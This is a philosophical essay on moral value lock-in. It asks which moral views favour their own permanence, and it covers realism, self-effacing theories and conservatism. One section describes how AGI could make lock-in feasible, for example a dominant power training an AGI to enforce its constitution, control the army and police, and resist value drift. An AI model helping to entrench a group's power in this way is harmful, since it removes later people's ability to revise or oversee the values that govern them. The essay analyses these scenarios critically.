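# Why moral views favour their own lock-in, and whether locking in values can be justified

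## What it means to lock in a moral view

A moral view is a set of claims about what is good, right or owed, and its holder may be a person, a movement or a whole society. Lock-in of a moral view is an event after which that view is very likely to keep guiding the future for an extremely long time. Rulers have often wanted something like this, mostly without success. The philosophical discussion is recent, and much of it comes from longtermism, the position that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) opens with a passage from *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of longtermism's main defenders. MacAskill compares history to molten glass. Society can still take many shapes, but at some point the glass may set, and its shape, whether beautiful or deformed, will then be much harder to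 change.

People with very different politics can each have a reason to lock in their values. A liberal democrat who could make sure that no fascist or communist regime ever replaced liberal democracy would have an obvious reason to do so. A fascist or a communist in power would have the same kind of reason to shut out the other two. Each only has to take their own values seriously and notice that the others would undo them; they needn't be unusually hungry for power. MacAskill gives a version of this case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, and remarks that declining to lock in one's values can seem reckless. But at most one of the three can be right, and because the argument applies equally well to all of them, it can't be used to decide which of them, if any, should act on it.

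The puzzle is compelling partly because people confuse four attitudes. The liberal believes that people should be free to choose their religion. She also wants others to agree, so she argues with them. She wants the agreement to last, so she supports schools that teach the belief to children. She may also want to make it impossible for any later generation to give the belief up. Each of these attitudes needs its own reason. Plenty of people hold moral beliefs they don't want to spread, and someone can campaign all her life for a view while wanting it to survive only as long as it withstands criticism.

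Ordinary politics shows the difference between wanting a view to last and making sure it cannot be abandoned. In *The Eternal Power Elite*, a review of the sociologist Paul Starr's book on entrenchment, Wolfe says that the winners in a normal democracy assemble a majority and pass their laws, and the losers know they can come back. Winners who change the rules so that the losers cannot come back are doing something different. Ideological fanatics tend not to make this distinction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes people so certain of their righteousness that they resist further reflection and try to lock in what they already believe.

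### Definitions of lock-in and value drift

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. He sorts existential catastrophes, in which humanity permanently loses its potential, by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* has a similar definition, in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future.

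Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject this approach in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Calling something "impossible to change" leaves open who is unable to change what. Suppose a government staffs itself with officials it has designed to dislike any repeal of its founding law. The officials have the votes and the legal power to repeal it, but they never will. Whether change is "possible" here depends on which options we count the officials as having, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt there is a good way to decide that.

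Under one definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Global value lock-in is the special case in which many different values could end up guiding powerful actors before that time, but only a small subset still could afterwards. Suppose that in one decade ten ideologies each have a 10 percent chance of prevailing in the long run, and in the next decade one of them has a 99 percent chance. Under this definition, lock-in happened somewhere in between, even if the people in charge could still reverse course.

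Finnveden and colleagues define these probabilities as the forecasts of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict things like the weather. A person can therefore say that an institution has a 50 percent chance of being very stable, meaning that she is unsure which forecast this observer would make.

They admit that the definition counts as lock-in both a rash decision to fix one person's best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though still willing to. This weakness is tolerable in a paper about technical feasibility, but it is serious for anyone asking whether lock-in can be justified, since most people would judge the two cases very differently.

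MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the word awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state from which there is no escape, whereas some of the central cases involve rulers who could change society but won't. Society can also keep changing after a lock-in. If either the United States or China became the single dominant power, its system of government might change a great deal afterwards, yet which of the two it was could still affect the value of the future. There is also no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty. He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good one should expect the future to be. His term is better for forecasting, but "lock-in" is still more convenient for discussing values, provided that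 it means a very low probability of change and not a physical impossibility.

People who favour lock-in usually fear value drift, another term that is used in different ways. *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found uses ranging from any change in values to a gradual loss of altruistic motivation. The most useful sense here is a change in values that the people who held the earlier values would not endorse. In this sense, a citizen who comes to love a dictator after years of propaganda has drifted, but one who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has not, if she was always willing to follow good arguments. Harder cases are common. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a philosopher's post on a Cardiff University blog, considers someone who values remaining child-free, adopts a child, and afterwards values being a parent more.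 This is drift if her earlier self would not have endorsed the change, but she may have had no settled opinion about it.

### How cases of lock-in differ

Substantive lock-in seeks to fix particular moral conclusions, such as reverence for one religion or a permanent ban on certain weapons. Procedural lock-in leaves the conclusions open but fixes the conditions under which people may debate and revise their values, for example by requiring a democratic vote on all of civilisation's large decisions. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

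Procedure can be hard to separate from substance, though. MacAskill would like to eliminate the risk of value lock-in, but if some lock-in is unavoidable, he wants the values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) objects that preserving a plurality of values is different from tolerating people whose views are closed-minded and averse to moral risk. Those people will see a procedure designed to reward exploration as a moral conclusion that others have already reached.

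Entrenching a value or rule means making it harder to change, by any amount, and lock-in is the extreme case. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules such as a supermajority requirement for constitutional amendments, from functional entrenchment, which works by changing who has power and what they want. Congress could legally repeal Social Security, the American public pension programme, but Franklin Roosevelt designed it to create supporters who would defend it, and he boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. A moral view can likewise become very hard to dislodge without any law protecting it.

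Modest entrenchment may also grow. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their rule for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Writers on lock-in disagree about how long it has to last. Finnveden and colleagues reserve the term "global value lock-in" for periods of at least millions of years. *What is lock in*, a survey by the group Formation Research, has a much lower threshold. It counts a feature as locked in if it stays constant over a long period, within error bounds that the researcher picks for each study. The pyramids of Giza qualify after about 4,500 years. The exact threshold probably matters little to the ethics, because a value that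 people cannot dislodge for three thousand years already binds about a hundred generations.

It matters who locks in a moral view and who has to live with the result. Ord's three kinds of dystopia, which the Formation Research survey sets out, differ in this respect. In an undesired dystopia, people dislike their world but cannot coordinate to leave it. In an enforced one, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired one, people mistakenly want the world they have. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might need no coercion, because rulers who can design the next generation can design it to approve of them. He also considers people who alter their own minds, such as a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith. This binds only the zealot, unless he holds power for a very long time. Benevolent planners also raise the issue of authority. Schliesser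 complains that members of MacAskill's movement presume to act as humanity's legislators when neither the living nor the unborn have authorised them to.

### Why permanence has become a practical question

Past regimes collapsed because foreign armies defeated them, their leaders died and successors had different ideas, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers or citizens rebelled. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove most of these causes.

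Storing the values is the easier part of locking them in. Writing records only a little of what people thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. With AGI, an institution could preserve a whole mind that had spent years learning what the founders meant, and ask it about each new case. Digital copies need not decay. If the institution keeps many copies and goes by the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Repetition protects calculations in the same way. A computation of w steps needs extra hardware in proportion only to log w, so the total work grows as w log w.

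The institution also needs staff who will act on those values. Human officials have always had desires of their own, but AI systems might not if researchers solve the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. MacAskill describes what a dominant power could do if the problem were solved. It could write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, give that AGI control over the army and police, and store copies of it in several places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions have kept their goals. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

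Generational turnover might end as well, either because medicine stops ageing or because AI systems, which do not age, hold power. The historical evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in Soviet and Chinese communism. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

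They argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They think their argument is solid on storing values and on defending an institution that is already dominant. They are less sure about alignment and long-term drift, and concede that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about lock-in for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could keep its values by stagnating.

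The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is unconvinced by the version of this argument in MacAskill's book. He thinks it mixes up two routes to stable values. In the first, one immortal power takes over the world and freezes its values. In the second, competition among many actors gradually selects the most competitive values. He argues that immortality contributes much less to the takeover route than MacAskill supposes. It does not bring control of the world, because immortals can compete with one another, as bacteria do. It does not bring stable values either, since firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change greatly, and software "consistently rots" although nothing forces it to die. Hanson finds only one scenario remotely adequate, in which a single AI system very quickly outstrips everyone else, and he doubts that this will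 happen. Even then, he expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

Hanson's examples count against the idea that immortality alone would produce lock-in. They are weaker evidence against the fuller proposal, because no nation has ever been able to consult an unaltered copy of its founders or replace its officials with tested duplicates. His doubt about world control is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume a dominant institution and ask whether it could last, leaving open how likely one is to arise. In a later essay, MacAskill partly fills this gap by suggesting that AGI systems could enforce treaties between rival countries, or that defence could become so much easier than attack that several powers each keep what they hold. Both suggestions are speculative. Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but in *Weak point in "most important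 century": lock-in* he treats it as a weak point in his larger argument about the present era. Even if aliens limited lock-in to a billion years, that would be long enough for the moral question to matter.

### Realism, anti-realism and moral uncertainty

One gap in the feasibility argument is philosophical. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. This might happen if some form of moral realism is correct. In that case, only institutions that refused to carry out some philosophical investigations could keep widely different values forever.

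Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist can say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone, including every slave, approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way, and many think values depend on the attitudes of the people who hold them. Such an anti-realist may oppose slavery just as fiercely, but she thinks her opposition rests on what she and others care about, with no further fact behind it.

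Anti-realists can still make mistakes about values. On one account, a person's idealised values are those she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed, and she can be wrong about what they are. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* raises the possibility that small differences in how one spells out "perfectly wise and informed" could lead the same person to confident but very different values. Her idealised values would then be under-defined, and she could lock in one version without noticing that there were others.

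A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Moral uncertainty means having credence in more than one moral view. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book on the subject. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and 0.4 in a view that forbids lying even when a lie would do more good. She may know exactly what a particular lie would bring about and still not know whether to tell it. If she locked in utilitarianism for everyone, there would be, by her own estimate, a 40 percent chance that she had made the wrong view permanent.

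## Which moral views favour their own permanence and which do not

Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism has an obvious reason not to lock it in, since it might be wrong. But few people put a number on their doubts about their own morality, and for everyone else there is a short argument from holding a view to wanting it to last for ever.

Anyone who holds a moral view can use it to rank possible futures. Futures in which people follow the view will usually rank above futures in which they follow a different one, because people who follow it do more of what is good according to it. The longer people follow it, the higher the future ranks, and a future in which they never drop it ranks highest. So anyone who holds the view has a reason to make its acceptance permanent. A view is self-endorsing if, by its own standards, its continued acceptance is better than the alternatives.

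An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose that, by M's standard, a century in which people follow M is worth 10 and a century after they have abandoned it is worth 4. Each century there is a 1 percent chance that they abandon it for good. Over the next 10,000 centuries, they will follow M for about 100 centuries on average, so the expected total value is about 40,600. Eliminating the risk would raise the total to 100,000, while doubling the value of the present century would add only 10.

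The argument needs four premises:

- M ranks outcomes, including outcomes that are centuries away.
- People's acceptance of M serves the aims that M sets.
- M permits the means that would make it permanent.
- M gives no weight to the chance that M itself is mistaken.

Ordinary moral views often fail at least one of these conditions. Acceptance is the easiest to misjudge, because people confuse it with power. MacAskill argues that, whatever someone values, keeping power helps them protect or promote it. This is plausible, but it concerns power rather than acceptance. A utilitarian government could run a country where no ordinary citizen had heard of utilitarianism.

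Some people value permanence directly, so they don't need the argument for lock-in. MacAskill describes preferences of this kind, such as wanting to obey a particular religious teacher and also wanting to keep that preference. Most people who want their values to last want this because of what they expect the values to achieve, and for them the argument's premises matter.

### What it means for a view to recommend itself

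Philosophers have studied self-recommendation most carefully in the theory of belief. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis considered inductive methods, which are rules for deciding how strongly to believe something given the evidence. Someone can use an inductive method to estimate many quantities, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis called a method immodest if someone using it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. In symbols, method C is immodest if E_C(A(C) | e) ≥ E_C(A(C′) | e) for every rival C′, where E_C(A(C′) | e) is the estimate that a user of C would make, on evidence e, of the accuracy of C′.

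Lewis thought it unreasonable to trust a method that fails this test. If someone trusts C, and C gives a higher estimate for the accuracy of C′ than for its own, she should switch to C′, so her trust in C cannot be stable. Passing the test proves much less because, as Lewis remarks, "immodesty is too easy to come by." He borrows the example of a fortune teller who checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes".

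The test can pick out a bad method even when it is hard to pass. Lewis applied it to a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose someone draws balls of k possible colours from an urn and wants to know how likely the next one is to be red. If r of her first s balls were red, Carnap's formula gives (r + λ/k) / (s + λ). It is as if she had also drawn λ imaginary balls, spread evenly over the colours, so a large λ makes her slow to learn from the real ones. Lewis measured accuracy by mean squared error and found that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given sample. But if every ball so far has been red, that value is zero, which would make her certain after a single red ball that the next one will be red too. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and blamed the measure of accuracy. If the measure ignores errors in situations that the evidence has already ruled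 out, every value of λ passes the test.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007, later a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement*, 2010), Adam Elga argues that a method which recommends a competing method is incoherent. He discusses the conciliatory view, on which you should move at least a little towards the opinion of a respected friend who disagrees with you. If you hold this view and your friend rejects it, then by your own view you should become less confident in it.

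Elga thinks that an inductive method is defective if it requires its user to switch to a method with contrary instructions. He illustrates the defect with an example adapted from Lewis. The editors of *Consumer Reports* tell readers to buy only toaster X, but also to ignore *Consumer Reports* and trust *Smart Shopper*, whose editors recommend only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. Elga concludes that any fundamental policy, rule or method must be dogmatic about its own correctness, where "fundamental" means that no other method governs or evaluates its use. Someone can still coherently move towards other people's views about the weather or politics while holding firm about how to treat disagreement itself.

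Part of this carries over to morality. If someone treats a moral view as her final standard of right action, she must think its rivals are mistaken wherever they conflict with it, or she is being incoherent.

Someone who thinks a moral view is right need not want to lock it in so that people in the year 3000 can't doubt it. Most people's moral views aren't fundamental in Elga's sense, either. A utilitarian usually became one by thinking about arguments and examples, and the same kind of thinking could change her mind again. She may have to be dogmatic about that way of thinking, but not about utilitarianism. Also, recommending an inductive method means recommending that people use it, whereas a moral theory can be correct about which acts are right even if everyone would be better off believing something else.

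Self-recommendation is also no evidence that a view is true. Elga imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors can reply that they had no choice, since they could not consistently recommend their own toasters while ranking a magazine with contrary toaster advice above theirs. That is a good defence of their consistency, but because they would have had to rank themselves first whichever toasters they recommended, the ranking is no evidence that the toasters are good. Likewise, if false moral views are as likely as true ones to rank their own acceptance highest, as fascism, communism and liberalism all can, then discovering that a view does so should leave everyone's credence in it unchanged.

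### Theories that may do better if people don't believe them

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to reject some utilitarian conclusions, or even to avoid the theory altogether, if they were likely to apply it badly. Philosophers call this an esoteric morality, because only a few people are supposed to know about it. The premise that acceptance of a view serves its aims is false for self-effacing views, whose aims are best served when people do not believe them.

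Consequentialism is the family of theories with one ultimate moral aim, that outcomes be as good as possible. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that if everyone were a pure do-gooder, someone who always tries to produce the best outcome, the world would probably be worse by consequentialist standards than if people had certain other motives. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on them. They would also make self-serving mistakes. A person who wants someone dead can easily convince himself that the death would be for the best, so it is better if people have a strong disposition not to kill, even when they believe that killing would do some good.

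He denies that this counts against consequentialism. A theory can be the best one even if nobody ought to believe it, and although we may hope that the moral truth is less convoluted than that, we cannot assume it. He also denies that a theory supports a belief by recommending it. If a false theory told people to make themselves believe that the Earth is flat, that belief would not become any more credible.

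*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, an article from 2008, disputes Parfit's defence. Parfit relies on a difference between trying to do the best acts and trying to acquire the best dispositions, but the article argues that the second can fail for the same reasons as the first. A person who is bad at judging which acts will have good effects may be just as bad at judging which dispositions will. This is a fair worry about whether consequentialists can use their theory at all, but it doesn't support the premise that belief in consequentialism promotes consequentialist aims.

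Nikhil Venkatesh (2021) argues in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?* that even if it would be bad for everyone to accept consequentialism, it doesn't follow that any particular person should reject it. He uses a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman in which a child falls through thin ice while several adults stand around the pond. If two of them go out, everyone drowns, but if you know that none of the others will move, you should go. Similarly, one committed consequentialist in a world of ordinary people may do a great deal of good, for instance by going into politics and breaking promises whenever that helps her relieve poverty. This would hardly reduce other people's trust in promises. But if consequentialism would do damage once most members of a society accepted it, then by its own standard the society as a whole ought not to accept it. Venkatesh admits that this result is odd,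 since a society might have to discourage its members from holding a morality that is true and that each of them would be right to believe.

Locking in a moral view means making a whole civilisation keep it, so groups matter more than individuals here. If Venkatesh's argument works, it blocks the inference for groups, where the inference would do the most harm. A consequentialist could then be right to believe her theory and still have no reason to want everyone to believe it for ever.

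The consequentialist still ranks futures, so she may want to lock in whichever beliefs would have the best effects, perhaps some version of ordinary morality with strong rules against killing and lying. She would then have consequentialist reasons for locking in beliefs other than consequentialism. But the most useful beliefs may change as circumstances do, and if nobody remembers why the rules were chosen, nobody will notice when they stop working. Sidgwick's proposal would avoid this by having a few people keep that knowledge, but it would give permanent influence to a group that the public cannot question.

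Any theory might become self-effacing in strange enough circumstances. Venkatesh cites Parfit's examples in which Satan threatens to cause enormous suffering if people accept a particular theory. Any plausible theory would then require people to stop accepting it to avoid the suffering, so no view favours its own acceptance in every possible situation. The ethics of lock-in depends instead on whether a view favours its own acceptance in the situations people are likely to face.

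### Duties that each person has for herself

Two people can both believe that lying is wrong and still disagree about whether to lock that belief in. One wants there to be as little lying as possible, while the other thinks that she herself must not lie. Parfit calls the first kind of aim agent-neutral, because everyone shares it, and the second kind agent-relative, because it gives each person a different aim. He notes that on an agent-relative view, it would be wrong for me to coerce people even if doing so would reduce the total amount of coercion.

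Suppose that a government campaign of lies, lasting ten years, would make everyone honest for ever. Someone who wants less lying should support the campaign, because it would prevent far more lies than it involved, but someone who thinks that she must not lie should refuse to take part, however much lying it would prevent. So the content of a moral view, here that lying is wrong, doesn't determine whether the view supports lock-in. As Parfit points out, a consequentialist can count deception, coercion and betrayal as making outcomes worse, and the usual argument for permanence then applies to her opposition to them.

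An agent-relative view mainly fails to satisfy the premise about permitted means. It may also fail the one about outcomes, because a person who asks only what she must not do need not rank futures at all. But few people ask only that. Someone who would never lie may still prefer a future full of honest people, and she may do a lot to bring it about by teaching, arguing and setting an example. She can welcome permanence if people arrive at it freely, but she cannot lie to them to achieve it. Schliesser complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to the significance of conscience. Conscience matters here because a person with such a conscience will sometimes refuse to help produce a future that she would rank above the alternatives.

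### How much of the future a view cares about

The argument for lock-in depends mostly on the length of the future, so it weakens quickly for anyone who gives distant times less weight. Suppose the person who holds M in the earlier example counts each year as 1 percent less important than the year before. The next century then has about 37 percent of this century's weight, and the century that begins a thousand years from now has about 0.004 percent. The gain from removing all risk of abandonment falls from 59,400 to about 0.05, and improving the present century by half a percent would be worth nearly as much. Someone with these priorities could therefore care passionately about M but have almost no interest in making it permanent.

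Limited aims can have the same effect. A person whose morality consists mostly of duties to her family and neighbours has little reason to control what strangers believe in a million years. A movement that wants to eradicate one disease can disband when it succeeds. But some narrow aims require permanence. Finnveden and colleagues observe that people with many different values might agree that certain catastrophes, such as the use of weapons powerful enough to bring down civilisation, must never happen. Preventing something for ever takes permanent arrangements, even if their supporters have no other plans for the future.

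Among views that care about the distant future, it matters whether their values are satiable, meaning that modest resources would satisfy them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked Finnveden whether a dominant power might accept some risk of value drift in exchange for ten times as much data storage. He replied that such a power would be extremely rich in any case. If its values were satiable, it could happily spend much of its surplus on preventing small chances of terrible events. If its values were insatiable, so that more resources always brought more of what it valued, it would notice that most resources lie elsewhere in the universe and become "obsessed with avoiding unwanted value drift". He made exceptions for powers that care less about later times or don't much mind the most probable kinds of drift.

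The second kind of value has more to lose if later generations stop caring about it. Suppose one group wants everyone on Earth to live comfortably and another wants as many happy people as the universe can support. Their descendants lose interest in both aims and devote 99 percent of all resources to monuments, though they keep everyone on Earth comfortable out of habit. The second group has then lost almost everything it hoped for, even though the first group's aim is still fully met.

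People with insatiable values also have more to gain from taking risks, which qualifies Finnveden's contrast. Suppose a power could increase all its resources tenfold by accepting some chance of drift, and drift would make those resources worthless by its current standard. If its values are insatiable and grow in proportion to resources, it should accept any chance of drift below 90 percent. A power whose values are already satisfied gains nothing from the extra resources and should refuse even a 1 percent chance. Insatiable values therefore make drift a bigger worry mainly when protection takes few resources compared with what it protects. Finnveden thinks this depends on how much data needs elaborate backups. Backing up everything that way would be a heavy burden, but backing up only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little.

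### Views that expect to change

A fallibilist about ethics thinks that some of her present moral beliefs are probably wrong, although she doesn't know which. When she ranks futures, she gives weight to the possibility that people will discover her mistakes. A future in which everyone keeps her current beliefs forever is therefore a bad prospect by her own standards, because people would keep her mistakes too.

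A fallibilist may still want some things to last, and could support a permanent ban on certain kinds of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a group very unsure of what it wants could leave the decision to later people, while trying to secure good conditions for their deliberation. They add that, if lock-in becomes possible, it may be important to stop anyone from permanently locking in bad and inflexible values.

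Elga's argument explains why someone can, without hypocrisy, be open-minded about slavery, animals, property and God while holding fixed her fundamental rule for revising beliefs. That rule cannot coherently require her to replace it with a competing one, and she needs something fixed to decide what would count as learning that she was wrong. This doesn't show that she should impose her rule on anyone else or prevent later people from choosing a different one.

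### Five views compared

The table applies the four premises to five familiar views. Total utilitarianism holds that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. John Rawls's political liberalism holds that basic political principles should be ones that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks can all accept.

| View | Does it rank distant futures? | Does acceptance serve its aims? | Does it permit the means? | Does it ignore its own possible error? | Does it favour its own permanence? |
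|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes, with no discount for time | Unclear, and perhaps not for whole societies | Yes, if the benefits exceed the costs | Yes, in its simple form | Only if belief in it does the most good |
| A religion on which salvation depends on right belief | Yes, unless the world will end soon | Yes, because belief is part of the aim | Sometimes, though not if faith must be free | Usually | Yes, strongly |
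| Kantian duty | Only in a secondary way | Yes, if people then do their duty | Not if they involve deception or coercion | Usually | Only through free conviction |
| Political liberalism | To some extent | Yes, because its institutions need support | Only those that respect basic liberties | Yes about basic liberties, no about the good life | Yes for the framework, no for any one way of life |
| Fallibilism | Yes, by values it may revise | Only until people find something better | Mostly those that people can reverse | No | No for its conclusions, perhaps for open inquiry |

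A religion which teaches that souls are lost without the right belief comes closest to satisfying every premise of the argument for lock-in. Its followers see each generation that gives up the belief as a disaster in itself, whereas a utilitarian values belief only as a way to bring about good outcomes, which it may not do. Their aim is also never finally achieved, since saving one generation does not save the next. The only serious doubt is about the means, because some believers hold that compelled faith saves nobody.

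Total utilitarianism favours its own permanence less clearly than its reputation suggests. A utilitarian wants the future to contain as much wellbeing as possible for as long as possible, and this impartial, unlimited concern for the future makes lock-in attractive. But whether she should also want people to remain utilitarians depends on what large numbers of utilitarians would be like, and Parfit and Venkatesh both give reasons to be pessimistic about that.

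Political liberals may want the rules that protect disagreement to last forever without wanting to make everyone agree about the good life. A liberal may be quite sure that no government should persecute people for their religion while having no opinion about which religion is true. Finnveden and colleagues give the related example of libertarians who might want very long-lasting constraints on interference with individual freedom.

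Adherents of almost every moral view that concerns the future would prefer a future in which people kept acting as the view requires. Far fewer views give their adherents reason to make everyone accept the view for ever, by whatever means work. To do so, a view has to be held confidently, be impartial, give weight to the distant future and depend on people believing it. Some missionary religions and revolutionary ideologies qualify, but most people's everyday morality does not, because it includes special duties, limits what one may do to others and is mostly concerned with the nearer future. That is limited comfort, because a lock-in needs only one powerful group that holds a view meeting these conditions.

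## The reasons adherents have for wanting their values to last

Members of such a group would probably defend themselves by saying that they love what they have and can't bear to think of people throwing it away, or that they know who will take over if they give up control. These reasons don't involve ranking possible futures, and they can explain why permanence is attractive whether or not the values are correct.

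### Valuing something and wanting it to continue

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, describes valuing as a mixture of attitudes. Someone who values opera believes that it is valuable, but she also tends to feel delighted or upset by what happens to it, thinks those feelings are appropriate, and sees reasons to act on its behalf. Scheffler concludes that there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If someone claimed to value opera but didn't mind if every opera house closed tomorrow, we would doubt that she valued it.

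This concern extends beyond a person's own death. Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own has ended, and he asks his audience to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be dismayed, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher would see little point in carrying on, even though she never expected to live to see a cure. In a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anybody dying early. Scheffler thinks people would still lose confidence in much of what they do. He concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

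People respond to death partly by joining traditions, which Scheffler defines as practices organised so that what people value outlasts any one lifetime or generation. A member of a tradition can think of herself as looking after values that will one day belong to others.

So anyone who values something has a reason to care about what later people value. If humanity survived but lost interest in medicine, the cancer researcher's project would fail, just as it would if the asteroid had struck. She needs successors who share some of her values. But they only need to care about curing cancer until they have cured it, and her project can succeed even if they could have lost interest. Her reasons support training students and raising money for laboratories, but they don't obviously support taking away later researchers' choice about whether to continue her work.

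Scheffler does not go as far as endorsing lock-in. He thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values, but that we also want humanity to survive even though its values will change in ways we can't foresee and won't always like. His earlier essay *Immigration and the significance of culture* (2009) argues that attempts to stop a culture from changing are misdirected, and that the legitimate way to preserve a culture is to extend its inherited practices and ideals creatively. On this account, people who keep a tradition going also have to be able to alter it.

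A devoted member might still prefer a frozen tradition to an abandoned one. Whether she should depends on what is bad about losing it. In *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2013), a reply to Scheffler, Seana Shiffrin argues that his imagined asteroid would be so dispiriting because it would destroy valuable things for no reason, or for a bad one. She points out that some valuable things need to end, and although losing old values to new ones can be hard, she doesn't think that explains our reaction to the asteroid. She would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us and understood what we had valued and why.

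If Shiffrin is right, people who love a tradition should fear that conquest or neglect will end it, but they needn't fear that their great-grandchildren will examine it carefully and find something better. Lock-in would prevent both, which is more than they have reason to want unless they are sure that nobody could ever have a good reason to leave. Some religious believers are sure of this, but their case for permanence then depends on that certainty, since other people value their traditions just as deeply without being certain.

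### Loyalty to what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when more valuable replacements are available. Suppose you own a fine statue, and a sculptor could use its material to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought that if you happily agreed, you would be treating your statue as a mere container for beauty, when you ought to care about the statue itself. He also thought that people can reasonably keep things because of a personal connection, as he did with a favourite pencil eraser, and that we should accept some things as given. He allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh the bias.

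Jacob Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but denies that this gives us a reason to refuse replacements. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable. Even if you care about both dresses for their own sake, it isn't obvious that you have more to regret than if you had swapped one ten-dollar note for another.

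Nebel also asks what Cohen's principle implies once a replacement has already happened. One of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving was All Souls College, Oxford. If the college turned itself into a Christian rock record label, Cohen would surely want to reverse the change. But the label would now exist, and if it had some value of its own, his principle would give us a reason to keep it and no reason to bring back the old college.

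The same difficulty arises for moral views. If a liberal society gradually became a devout one with virtues of its own, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep liberalism before the change and a reason to keep the new religion after it. A liberal who wants liberalism to last for ever therefore can't rely on the principle, because it favours whichever valuable thing is already in place.

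Travis Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we have some reason to favour a familiar thing over a new one, because we become attached to things by living with them and breaking an attachment hurts. When the familiar thing is gone, we want it back for a while, and then we usually grow attached to something else. Quigley defends the tendency to form attachments on the grounds that people who never stop looking for improvements are likely to be miserable. Someone who was always ready to leave her husband for someone slightly better, for example, probably wouldn't have a happy marriage.

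Quigley suggests we could treat conservatism as a multiplier on the value of familiar things. A moderate conservative might use a multiplier of 1.2, while a multiplier of three would be extreme and indefensible. With a multiplier of 1.2, someone would give up a familiar moral view for any alternative that was more than 20 percent better. Someone who locks in a moral view refuses every alternative, however much better, which no finite multiplier would lead them to do.

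People born a thousand years from now won't be attached to our values unless somebody arranges it. If they grow up attached to different values, the pain of giving those up will be a reason to let them keep their own.

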